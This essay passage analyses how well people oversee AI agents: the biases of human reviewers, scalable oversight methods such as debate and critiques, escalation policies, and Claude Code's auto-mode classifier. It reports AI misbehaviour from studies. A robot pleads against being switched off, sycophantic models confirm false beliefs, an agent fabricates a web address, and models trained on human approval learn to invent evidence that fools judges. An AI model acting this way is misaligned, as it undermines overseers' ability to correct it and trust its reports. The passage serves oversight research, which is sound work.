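The 11 analysts who worked alone don't help much as a comparison, because they chose to work alone and were less experienced on average. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who had an agent, and they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The agent may be a large part of the reason, but nobody can tell how much of the difference it caused. The 86% figure is much better evidence because it rests on coin flips, which avoid this problem.

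Real AI agents lean toward some conclusions over others. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents data on an exposure and a disease, with neutral prompts that let them choose the method. The rate at which they reached a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between a framing that fitted prior beliefs and one that opposed them. Part of the gap came from whether the agents included variables describing events after the exposure, such as follow-up visits, which can distort an estimate of the exposure's total effect. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the variables that came after the exposure.

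A reviewer who knows what the right analysis looks like can remove some of the agent's bias by asking for that analysis, but one who relies on the agent to know can't. Turner would have the agent's standing instructions require it to state each analytic choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The researchers suggest, among other things, asking for the expert's view before the agent gives its own.

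Shared leanings also make asking a second person less useful. If two teams use the same model, their agreement may look like independent confirmation when both have just followed the model. The same problem arises if the colleague reviewing the inactive accounts asks another copy of the agent for its assessment.

### Warmth, flattery and the off switch

An agent can also influence people by being likeable, or by seeming to mind what happens to it. Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) tested the second possibility with a small humanoid robot in *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interacting People from Switching the Robot Off?* Eighty-five people worked through tasks with the robot, which behaved either sociably or like a machine. The experimenter then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was afraid of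 the dark.

Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on. Some felt sorry for it, and some didn't want to act against its will. The rest took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot didn't object. People hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine until it objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with the impression people had formed, so surprise may have contributed to the delay as much as sympathy did.

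Nothing depended on switching the robot off, and the experimenter had left the choice to the participants. A reviewer who watches an agent delete customer records has a much better reason to stop it, and a coding agent rarely pleads to stay on. Still, the experiment suggests that a protest can delay a shutdown, which matters when an agent has to stop within seconds.

Training a model to be warmer also seems to make it less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to give warmer and more empathetic answers. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores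 on standard benchmarks held up, so a company that relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the extra errors.

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people who talked to a sycophantic model were surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

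An agent may sway a reviewer more when it has information from their past conversations. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that tested five models with and without two weeks of conversation history from 38 people. The models often agreed with users more when they had the history, and for three of the five, a condensed profile of the user produced the largest increase. One model showed no significant change, so the effect seems to depend on how developers build the model.

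People don't always prefer an adviser that agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. This is encouraging if people wanted to be challenged, but less so if an argument framed in their own values can persuade them of almost anything. When participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks, the share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% for letting the adviser act on their behalf.

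Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, and their value judgements in 1 in 2,100. Milder cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind of distortion. These figures describe the potential for harm in a conversation and don't establish that the user came away believing something false.

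All of this evidence on warmth and flattery comes from robots, models tested on their own, or people using chatbots, mostly for advice. None of these experiments counted how many of an agent's bad actions a reviewer approved. The closest is Merritt's X-ray screening study, in which people who liked an automated system relied on it more early on, but that system was fictitious and did not converse with them.

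The most plausible inference for reviewers is that a sycophantic agent may give them the answer they hope for when they question it. A reviewer who asks "this is the test copy, right?" has shown which answer that is. If the agent says yes, the reviewer treats their own guess as confirmed. This is nearly the opposite of the experiment with the analysts, in which the agent kept its position and people changed theirs. In both cases the reviewer and the agent end up agreeing, but their agreement is very weak evidence that the action is safe.

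Reviewers might hesitate to refuse an agent that seems grateful or hurt, particularly one they have worked with for months, but this inference is weaker. Most people close a chat window without feeling guilty, and a reviewer with a queue of other agents has little time to get attached to any of them.

### Security analysts who cut the recommendation

Not everyone accepts an agent's conclusions. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre for *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Analysts there decide whether each automatic alert signals a real attack. The researchers built an agent, the Companion, which looked up the evidence on an alert and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could read the centre's systems but not change them. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts they picked themselves.

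Reviewers reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%). They agreed with its verdict in 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%). In the other 34, they deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one, often leaving the rest of the text nearly untouched.

Even the 69% figure overstates how compliant the analysts were. The Companion had labeled 38 of the alerts benign, and its drafts for those alerts contained no recommendations that analysts could remove. Analysts removed the recommendation from nearly half of the 70 drafts for alerts it had labeled uncertain or malicious.

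Local knowledge explains much of this independence. The analysts closed 26 of the Companion's 40 uncertain cases as benign, and 15 of those were alerts about a service that lets people reach their own computer from outside the network. Such traffic looks suspicious in isolation, but these analysts knew that university students often set up the service. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, had never heard of their farming cooperative. The Companion was also surely easier to overrule because it tended to hedge, while the agent in the experiment argued for one side.

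The analysts may instead have been choosing the quickest way to close an alert, which is to do nothing. Every change they made to a recommendation was in that direction. In signal detection terms, they had a higher threshold for acting than the Companion did, but this doesn't show whether they were any better at recognising attacks. In two of the 34 cases, someone had already taken the recommended action, which is a good reason to delete it. For most of the others, nobody knows who was right, because no independent analyst rechecked the alerts.

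The study also cannot show how much the Companion influenced the verdicts that analysts accepted. They read its draft before writing their own report, so without randomization we cannot tell agreement from deference. Verdicts conflicted outright in seven cases, where the Companion called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the Companion and the other six arguable.

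The analysts were wary of the Companion's evidence at first. In the first four weeks they used it on only three alerts, because it reported its findings as text and they couldn't tell a real result from an invented one. Use picked up after the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, which the model couldn't fabricate. It's less clear whether the wariness lasted. One analyst later told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", and on 91 of the 108 alerts nobody sent it a message after the opening request. On one alert it invented a suspicious web address that looked just like a genuine finding, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

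## What scalable oversight methods require of the human judge

Scalable oversight methods use AI systems to help a person find errors in an agent's work without searching all of it. The best-known methods are debate between AI systems, AI-written critiques, and splitting a task into parts small enough to check. A person, called the judge, still gives the verdict. Most of the research concerns judges who know too little, but these methods can also fail when the judge is tired, interrupted or hoping for a particular answer.

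### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, defend different answers to a question. They take turns arguing and attacking each other's claims, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards the winner, so both systems learn to make whatever arguments win. The hope is that true arguments will win, because lying convincingly should be harder than exposing a lie.

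Suppose the question is whether the administrator's twelve-step cleanup script touches only test data. One debater claims it does, and the other replies that step nine names the production database. If the first answers that step nine runs only in the test environment, the second can point to the line that sets the environment. Each reply narrows the dispute until the administrator can settle it by reading one line.

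That saves her from reading the rest of the script, but the method depends on how she reads that line. If she skips it and picks the debater that sounds more confident, the honest side loses its only advantage, that the line supports it. If she badly wants to run the script before four o'clock, she may accept a weak reply from the debater arguing that it is safe. When verdicts like hers feed into training, both systems learn that arguing a script is safe works well when the judge is in a hurry to run it.

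### Critiques

Critiques are a simpler arrangement. One model writes an answer, another lists what is wrong with it, and the judge reads both and judges the answer. The critic does most of the searching for faults, but the judge still has to decide whether each fault is real.

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they had model-written critiques of it. Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

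In that experiment, the people contributed mainly by rejecting false criticisms, which takes the kind of checking that a distracted judge skips. A distracted judge may also assume the work is fine when the critic finds nothing, stop reading, and approve whatever errors the critic missed. Because some criticisms really are wrong, a judge with a stake in the answer can easily dismiss the inconvenient ones too.

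### Splitting a task

Jeff Wu and colleagues showed how splitting works in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarises each short stretch of a novel, then summarises groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covers the book. People judge one step at a time, reading only the text that went into it instead of spending days on the whole novel. The finished summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books, though they often read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

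When a review is split into parts, each part takes little reading and little memory, so an interruption does less harm than it would halfway through a long script. But splitting also turns one hard review into hundreds of similar small ones, and people tend to stop reading long runs of similar requests. A biased judge also leans the same way on every part, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

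Some faults also come from how the parts interact. If one step of a script copies live customer records into a test table and a later step empties every test table, each step looks harmless by itself. Somebody has to check how the work was divided as well as each part.

Recursive debate combines debate with splitting. The debaters break a complex problem into simpler subproblems and argue about those. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) try to make this method more robust in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

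### Checking and doing

The case for all of these methods rests on a short argument:

1. Checking work is easier than doing it.
2. The judge's errors are limited.
3. Training on the judge's verdicts, or combining many of them, doesn't magnify those errors.

If all three premises hold, people can supervise systems that are better at the job than they are.

Checking a solution is plainly easier than finding one for a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a minute to verify. This is much less certain for work without a clear test of success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that on such tasks, human approval does not indicate correctness. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes early debates at OpenAI in which people played the AI systems. Dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language, or with arguments so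 tangled that their flaws were too hard to find.

Later experiments mostly created a knowledge gap by hiding information from the judge. Debaters could read a long story, while the judge had to answer questions about it without reading it. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that showing people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer didn't make them more accurate. Adding a round of rebuttals didn't help either, but showing people well-chosen extracts from the story did.

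Full debates have done better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue over several rounds, and judges picked the right answer 84% of the time. When a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, judges were right 74% of the time. The debates also used 68% as much text as the single-adviser sessions. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But checking was close to as easy as it can be in both experiments, because debaters could quote the story the questions were about and the judge could rely on the quotations being genuine.

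Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did not use a hidden text. They asked 507 people about little-known scientific developments, such as mirror-image molecules, and roughly half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy went from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and from 51% to 49% among people who questioned a single AI adviser.

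The 16-point gain is evidence for debate, but every question had two options, so just over half of the gain only brought people up to chance. After reading three rounds of argument, judges were still wrong about 42% of the time.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested the ordinary situation in which a person knows an AI system's answer and has to decide whether to believe it. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People guessed first, then questioned a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right. People who used the chatbot got 69% of the questions right, or 73% if they had first read its arguments for both answers. They would have done at least as well by always accepting the chatbot's own answers, which were right 75% of the time.

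Those averages don't show how well people told the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. The chatbot answered one question in four wrong, 192 in all, and people rejected 72 of those answers (37.5%). The overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, the same as for Reviewer B, the weaker of the two reviewers compared earlier. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both.

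### A hundred small checks

The second premise needs a number, because "few errors" can mean very different things for a single verdict and for a task made of many parts. Suppose a result is right only if all of 100 checks are right, that a judge gets each one right 99% of the time, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance that all 100 are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A judge who is right 99% of the time completes the whole set without a mistake only about 37% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the judge would have to be right 99.95% of the time, which is about one mistake in 1,950 checks.

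| Each check right | All 10 right | All 30 right | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

A small loss of attention matters far more over a long series of checks than in a single review. A judge whose accuracy slips from 99% to 95% would hardly notice the difference, but the chance of getting 100 checks in a row right falls from about 37% to 0.6%, if errors are independent. Even 99% is a generous assumption, since Anthropic's testers stopped only 14% of clearly dangerous commands.

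The effect of a judge's mistake depends on how the checks fit together. If a judge makes 100 checks for faults, each with 99% accuracy, and the job contains only one fault, the judge will catch it 99% of the time, and mistakes on the other 99 checks can only be false alarms. In a calculation or a summary of summaries, each result feeds into the next, so any one mistake can make the final result wrong.

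A distracted judge's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. Someone who takes a phone call may get every check wrong for ten minutes and none wrong afterwards. If all the mistakes fell in one job out of a hundred, the judge would still be right on 99% of checks, with 99 perfect jobs and one worthless one. That is better than the 37 good jobs out of 100 expected from independent mistakes, unless the worthless job mattered much more than the others, as work on a customer database might.

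Debate can avoid most of this compounding of the judge's errors. If one debater claims that all 100 steps are sound, the other has to name a step that isn't, and the judge checks only that one. A judge who errs at random on 1% of steps is then right 99% of the time. But the opponent chooses which step the judge checks. Suppose the judge's only error is a fixed misconception that makes one sound step out of the 100 look wrong. The judge's average accuracy across the steps is still 99%, but an opponent that knows about the misconception will point to that step and win every time.

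### What training does with a judge's mistakes

A system can learn to exploit a misconception like that through training, even if it never looks for one. Two judges might each get 10% of their ratings wrong before training begins. One has lapses at random, so she approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The other reads everything but always believes an answer that cites a source, and 10% of all answers are bad ones that cite an invented source.

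A developer who tested both judges before training would measure the same 10% error rate, but their errors affect training differently. The judge who has lapses approves good answers nine times as often as bad ones, so no strategy earns more approval than answering correctly. Her lapses slow training because the developer needs more ratings to get the same result. The credulous judge approves answers with invented sources every time, as he does good answers, and the invented sources are usually easier to produce. If training raises the share of such answers from a tenth to a half, his error rate rises from 10% to 50% without any change in how he judges.

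The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also distinguishes random errors in people's answers, which a method can overcome by asking enough times, from systematic errors, which require separate protection.

A method can guard against the judge's errors by assuming that the judge is wrong about some small, unknown share of questions, and reporting uncertainty whenever errors in that share could reverse the verdict. With the 100 necessary checks, one wrong step is enough to reverse the result, so the method would have to report uncertainty nearly every time. This approach would work better for conclusions supported by several separate lines of argument. UK AISI wants experiments with people on how much small changes in the inputs alter a method's outcome, and says it knows of no earlier work on this.

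In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's program or its answer to a reading question was correct. After standard training on human approval, the models were no better at either task, but people accepted 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 18 points more of the faulty programs. Although nobody had trained them to deceive, the models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for, but were still wrong in other ways.

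Debate does not by itself stop models from exploiting the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI model as the judge, describes this exploitation as the default outcome of training with debate unless developers restrict the debaters. Limiting the debaters to at most 150 words prevented it in those experiments, but such a short limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. A busy human judge would probably welcome the shorter arguments and never learn what the critic had no room to say.

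A judge's attention seldom lapses at random. Random lapses would do almost no harm to training, but consistent errors can shape what a model learns. If a judge tends to stop reading on the third page, training can teach a model to put its weak points on page four. A judge who is kinder to answers that agree with them also errs consistently, which is one plausible source of sycophancy. Tiredness may also make judges rely on quick cues such as length or a confident tone, and those cues are the same from one tired judge to the next.

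Approving live actions offers no such averaging. An administrator who misses one dangerous command can't correct the result by reading the next thousand carefully.

### Tired, hurried and upset judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that aligning AI systems with human values depends on open questions about human rationality, emotion and bias that only experiments can answer. They proposed running debates with people in place of the AI systems, long before models could debate well, to learn how well people judge debates and whether training improves their judgment.

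Researchers have since run many such experiments, but none of those described here seems to have deliberately distracted or upset some judges and compared them with the rest. Carro and colleagues varied the method and people's prior beliefs. Wen and colleagues gave people little time, but compared models before and after training rather than short time limits with long ones.

The researchers also designed their experiments to keep judges alert. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words a turn to help judges stay attentive, and each person judged only one debate. Recchia and colleagues excluded and replaced people who averaged less than two minutes a question or failed too many comprehension checks. These choices are sensible for testing a method, but they leave out the people who matter most to a company that uses the method all day. The results are better read as showing what these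 methods can achieve with a cooperative judge.

Recchia and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the effect of effort. Half the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, and this had no significant effect on their accuracy. The incentive was weak, because participants already received about £18 and the bonus, which nobody earned, depended on whether the same chatbot improved by at least 10 percentage points on similar questions when it imitated their questioning.

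In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name limited attention and throughput as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal from an overlapping group, says that research on biases in judgement has rarely informed how people evaluate AI systems' writing.

In its agenda, UK AISI asks whether more time to reflect improves ratings enough to justify collecting fewer of them. It notes that judges may use their time best by deciding both very easy and very hard cases quickly, since extra thought changes little in either. It also asks for ways to help auditors catch rare failures in a stream of almost entirely acceptable work. The agenda covers emotion much less. It lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots, but doesn't propose studying judges who are angry,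 frightened or fond of the system they are judging.

Researchers could test the effect of distraction fairly easily by showing all judges the same debates, interrupting half the judges partway through, and checking whether the honest debater keeps its advantage. To test partiality, they could tell half the judges that they can finish early if they approve the answer.

### Help that also needs checking

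AI assistance can make up for some lack of attention. A short debate gives the judge less to read, and an AI critic that flags a specific step shows a tired reviewer where to look. Assistance can also make people defer less to an AI's answer. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who had read arguments for both answers moved less towards the chatbot's view and were right more often when the chatbot was wrong. There was no clear improvement overall, and their probability estimates were slightly less accurate, but the result matters for oversight because a reviewer's job is to overrule wrong answers.

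The same assistance gives the judge another system to rely on, and the judge is as prone to automation bias with a critic as with the agent it criticises. Carro and colleagues found that a single AI adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research a model's long answers online, with or without guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones.

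Some of the early optimism about AI assistance may also have come from results that depended on people's prior knowledge. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. People could have achieved part of the overall success by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people can answer questions that the model gets wrong, and it requires no skill at spotting the model's mistakes.

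A company could instead use an AI judge, which doesn't get bored. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to weaker AI models, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (a drop that could be due to chance), and three small open models all got worse. Carro and colleagues also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI judge may also have the same blind spots as the debaters, especially if the same developer made them all.

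Assistance is more useful when it points to something the judge can check directly. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, extracts from the story helped people, but arguments about it didn't. If a critic flags that step nine names the production database, the administrator can read that step in a few seconds, even when she is distracted or upset. If the critic reports no problems, she has to read all twelve steps herself to check its claim.

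## Choosing which decisions reach a person

Even with good AI assistance, a reviewer can carefully examine only a limited number of requests in a day. Somebody has to decide which of an agent's actions to escalate (pass to a person for a decision) and which can go ahead under software checks alone.

When a reviewer's attention is limited, each request leaves less of it for the others, and a harmless request can use as much as a dangerous one. An escalation rule that judges each action separately by how dangerous it looks ignores this effect. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead treats oversight as a problem of allocating attention, in which designers weigh the burden of interruptions on people against the risk of irreversible errors.

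### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer whose judgement gets worse with every request beyond a certain number. Software gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The chance that the reviewer then stops a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

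Turan applied the formula to 125 possible actions of a coding agent and varied the threshold for escalation. Dangerous actions get through when the software escalates too little, because it allows them itself, and when it escalates too much, because the reviewer tires and approves them. With a capacity of 25, the best setting escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. Escalating everything was also worse than the best setting with a capacity of 10 (69% against 56%) and of 50 (39% against 22%). When Turan left fatigue out and assumed a perfect reviewer, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

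This is a simulation on 125 actions, with no human participants. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and the conclusion follows largely from that choice. Turan was also the only person to label the actions, and picked hard ones, so two-thirds of them count as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The labels are debatable. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one classed 87 of the actions as safe and the cautious one only 45. The percentages therefore illustrate how asking a person more often could make an agent less safe, but they aren't predictions. Overload is also a security problem, since an attacker could try to exhaust a reviewer.

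### What a filter can and can't fix

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in one sitting, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. On Turan's formula, the reviewer catches all the dangerous actions in the first 25 requests, 59% of those in the next 40 and 20% of those in the last 35:

(25 + 23.6 + 7) / 100 ≈ 56%

Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only 40 of the requests and keeps 90% of the dangerous ones. Over 40 requests the reviewer's reliability averages 94%, so the overall catch rate is

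0.90 × 0.94 ≈ 85%

The filter lets a tenth of the dangerous actions past without anybody seeing them, but total misses still fall from 44% to 15%.

Both figures assume that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If a fresh reviewer catches 17% and tires at the same relative rate, they catch about 9% without the filter and 14% with it. Even with a perfect filter and no fatigue, they would catch only 17%, so reducing the number of requests isn't enough when a reviewer misses most dangerous commands from the start.

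If the reviewer is that weak, the filter shouldn't send the decision to them at all. The filter picks out 90% of the dangerous actions, but the reviewer then approves most of them. Refusing all 40 requests automatically would stop the full 90%. It would also refuse many safe actions, about 35 if 5 of the original 100 were dangerous. Adding a person is worthwhile only if they can approve the safe actions without also approving the dangerous ones.

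### Risk, irreversibility and uncertainty

Turan suggests, as future work, escalating the actions for which review brings the greatest expected benefit. One simple way to calculate that benefit is

benefit of review = chance the action is wrong × harm if it is × chance the reviewer notices

Here are three actions with invented figures, measuring harm in hours of lost work:

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Hours lost if wrong | Chance the reviewer notices | Benefit of review |
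|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table, with the database named in the request | 1% | 1,000 | 80% | 8 hours |
| Run a setup script whose contents the request doesn't show | 5% | 1,000 | 5% | 2.5 hours |
| Edit a file that version control can restore | 20% | 2 | 80% | 0.3 hours |

A rule based on risk would put the script first, because its expected loss is 50 hours, compared with 10 for the deletion. But the reviewer can't judge a script they can't see, so having software inspect it, or running it where it can do no damage, would be better. A rule based on the agent's uncertainty would put the file edit first, even though a mistake there hardly matters. A rule based on irreversibility would put the deletion first, and reviewing the deletion is the best use of the reviewer's time.

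Irreversibility is an attractive test because few actions meet it. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% do, so a rule that identified exactly those actions would reduce 1,000 requests to 8. They are hard to identify because the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the circumstances. For example, discarding a project's unsaved changes does no harm if there are none. Anthropic now gives its classifier the state of the project before such a command runs, and checks whether a destination is public or private before the agent sends code there.

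Escalating decisions when an agent is uncertain works well only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In *READY or Not*, AI systems audited patients' records, for instance to decide whether someone had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and the confidence level determined whether a clinician would check the verdict. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which of its verdicts were wrong.

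Agents are often wrong without showing any sign of doubt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the runs, and an agent only expressed uncertainty in another 14. A rule that escalated all of these signs to a person would have missed the other 52 runs. Claude annotated the runs and no human repeated the annotation, so the counts are approximate.

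Even a perfectly calibrated agent needs to consider more than its own doubts to decide when to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person and each lack some information. An agent can search for the answer, work on other parts of its task, or ask. If it has other work to do, asking early may be better, because the person can answer while it works. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took account of how tasks delay one another reduced average losses by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for asking. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so the reduction is mostly in delay and effort, not in errors caught.

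Many systems combine several tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates an action if the agent's confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds a limit. Each is a sensible reason to ask, but any one of them can trigger a request, and the rule doesn't cap the total number of requests.

A budget for interruptions limits how often an agent can ask the user for input. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested such budgets with simulated users on customer service and similar tasks. The budgets reduced the demand on the user's attention, and when the evaluation penalized that demand, agents with a budget did better overall than agents that could ask freely. For dangerous actions, the designer also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. The safe choice is for the action to wait, because otherwise an agent that had used up its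 budget could delete a database without asking.

### Plans, single actions and batches

Approving a plan takes one decision, while approving its steps might take twelve. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission requests, but this doesn't show that people catch more problems in plans, because rejection rates don't measure the share of problems caught.

A better argument for reviewing plans is that many errors start early. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, the median error entered 18% of the way through. In 37 of the 95 runs, the error arose while agents were still receiving the task or deciding what to do. Catching a mistake then also spares the reviewer from checking the steps that would have followed. A plan also shows related steps together, so a reviewer can notice steps that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination.

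But 34 of the errors arose while agents were carrying out their decisions, and reading the plan might not have revealed those. A plan to "remove old test data" looks fine even if the agent later runs the command on the production database. A reasonable compromise for the administrator's twelve-step script would be to approve the plan once and then approve the one deletion with its exact target, which leaves two requests instead of twelve. Researchers could test whether people catch more errors in plans by planting the same error in a plan and in a single request, then counting how many reviewers stop each.

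Batching means saving up requests for a person to handle together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes letting mechanical work continue and collecting the judgement calls in one structured record for the morning. This avoids the interruptions that make reviewers lose their place, but it tires them with a long run of requests. In Turan's formula, the reviewer never recovers from fatigue. If a break restored the reviewer completely, they would catch every dangerous action in four sittings of 25 requests, compared with 56% in one sitting of 100. Real reviewers presumably recover only partly.

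A batch also lets software put the most worrying requests first, while the reviewer is fresh. Suppose it can get 60% of the dangerous actions into the first 25 of the 100 requests and the rest are spread evenly over the other 75. The reviewer catches all of the first group and about 41% of the second:

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.41 ≈ 76%

That is less than the filter's 85%, but the reviewer still sees every request. Batching works only when the agent can wait or has something else to do. An agent halfway through a change to a live system can't always leave it unfinished until morning.

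### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode gives most approval decisions to an AI classifier and returns them to a person only when the agent is repeatedly blocked. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode was the starting mode for these sessions on every plan by 12 November.

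The system first sets aside actions it treats as low-risk. Reading files needs no decision, and neither does editing files inside the project, since version control can usually restore them. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as irreversibly destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or weakening security.

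The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about any action the first flags. On its own, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. That raises d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6, so adding the second stage makes the classifier better at telling good actions from bad ones as well as less ready to block. The test included only 52 bad actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

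The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, a protection that human reviewers don't have. It also removed the results of the agent's searches and commands, where an attacker might hide instructions. One drawback is that when the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

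When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval, or stops if no user is present. A wrong block therefore usually leads to one more attempt, and the system doesn't routinely send dangerous actions to somebody who will probably approve them.

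In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The user could settle this in a second, but isn't asked because the classifier has already counted the request as consent. The classifier may also treat approval of one action as consent to a similar one, so one careless click can have effects well beyond the action on the screen.

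Results from real use favour auto mode, though they are hard to interpret. Among the flagged sessions mentioned earlier, 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't requested. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where 7 was harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower share at every level of severity.

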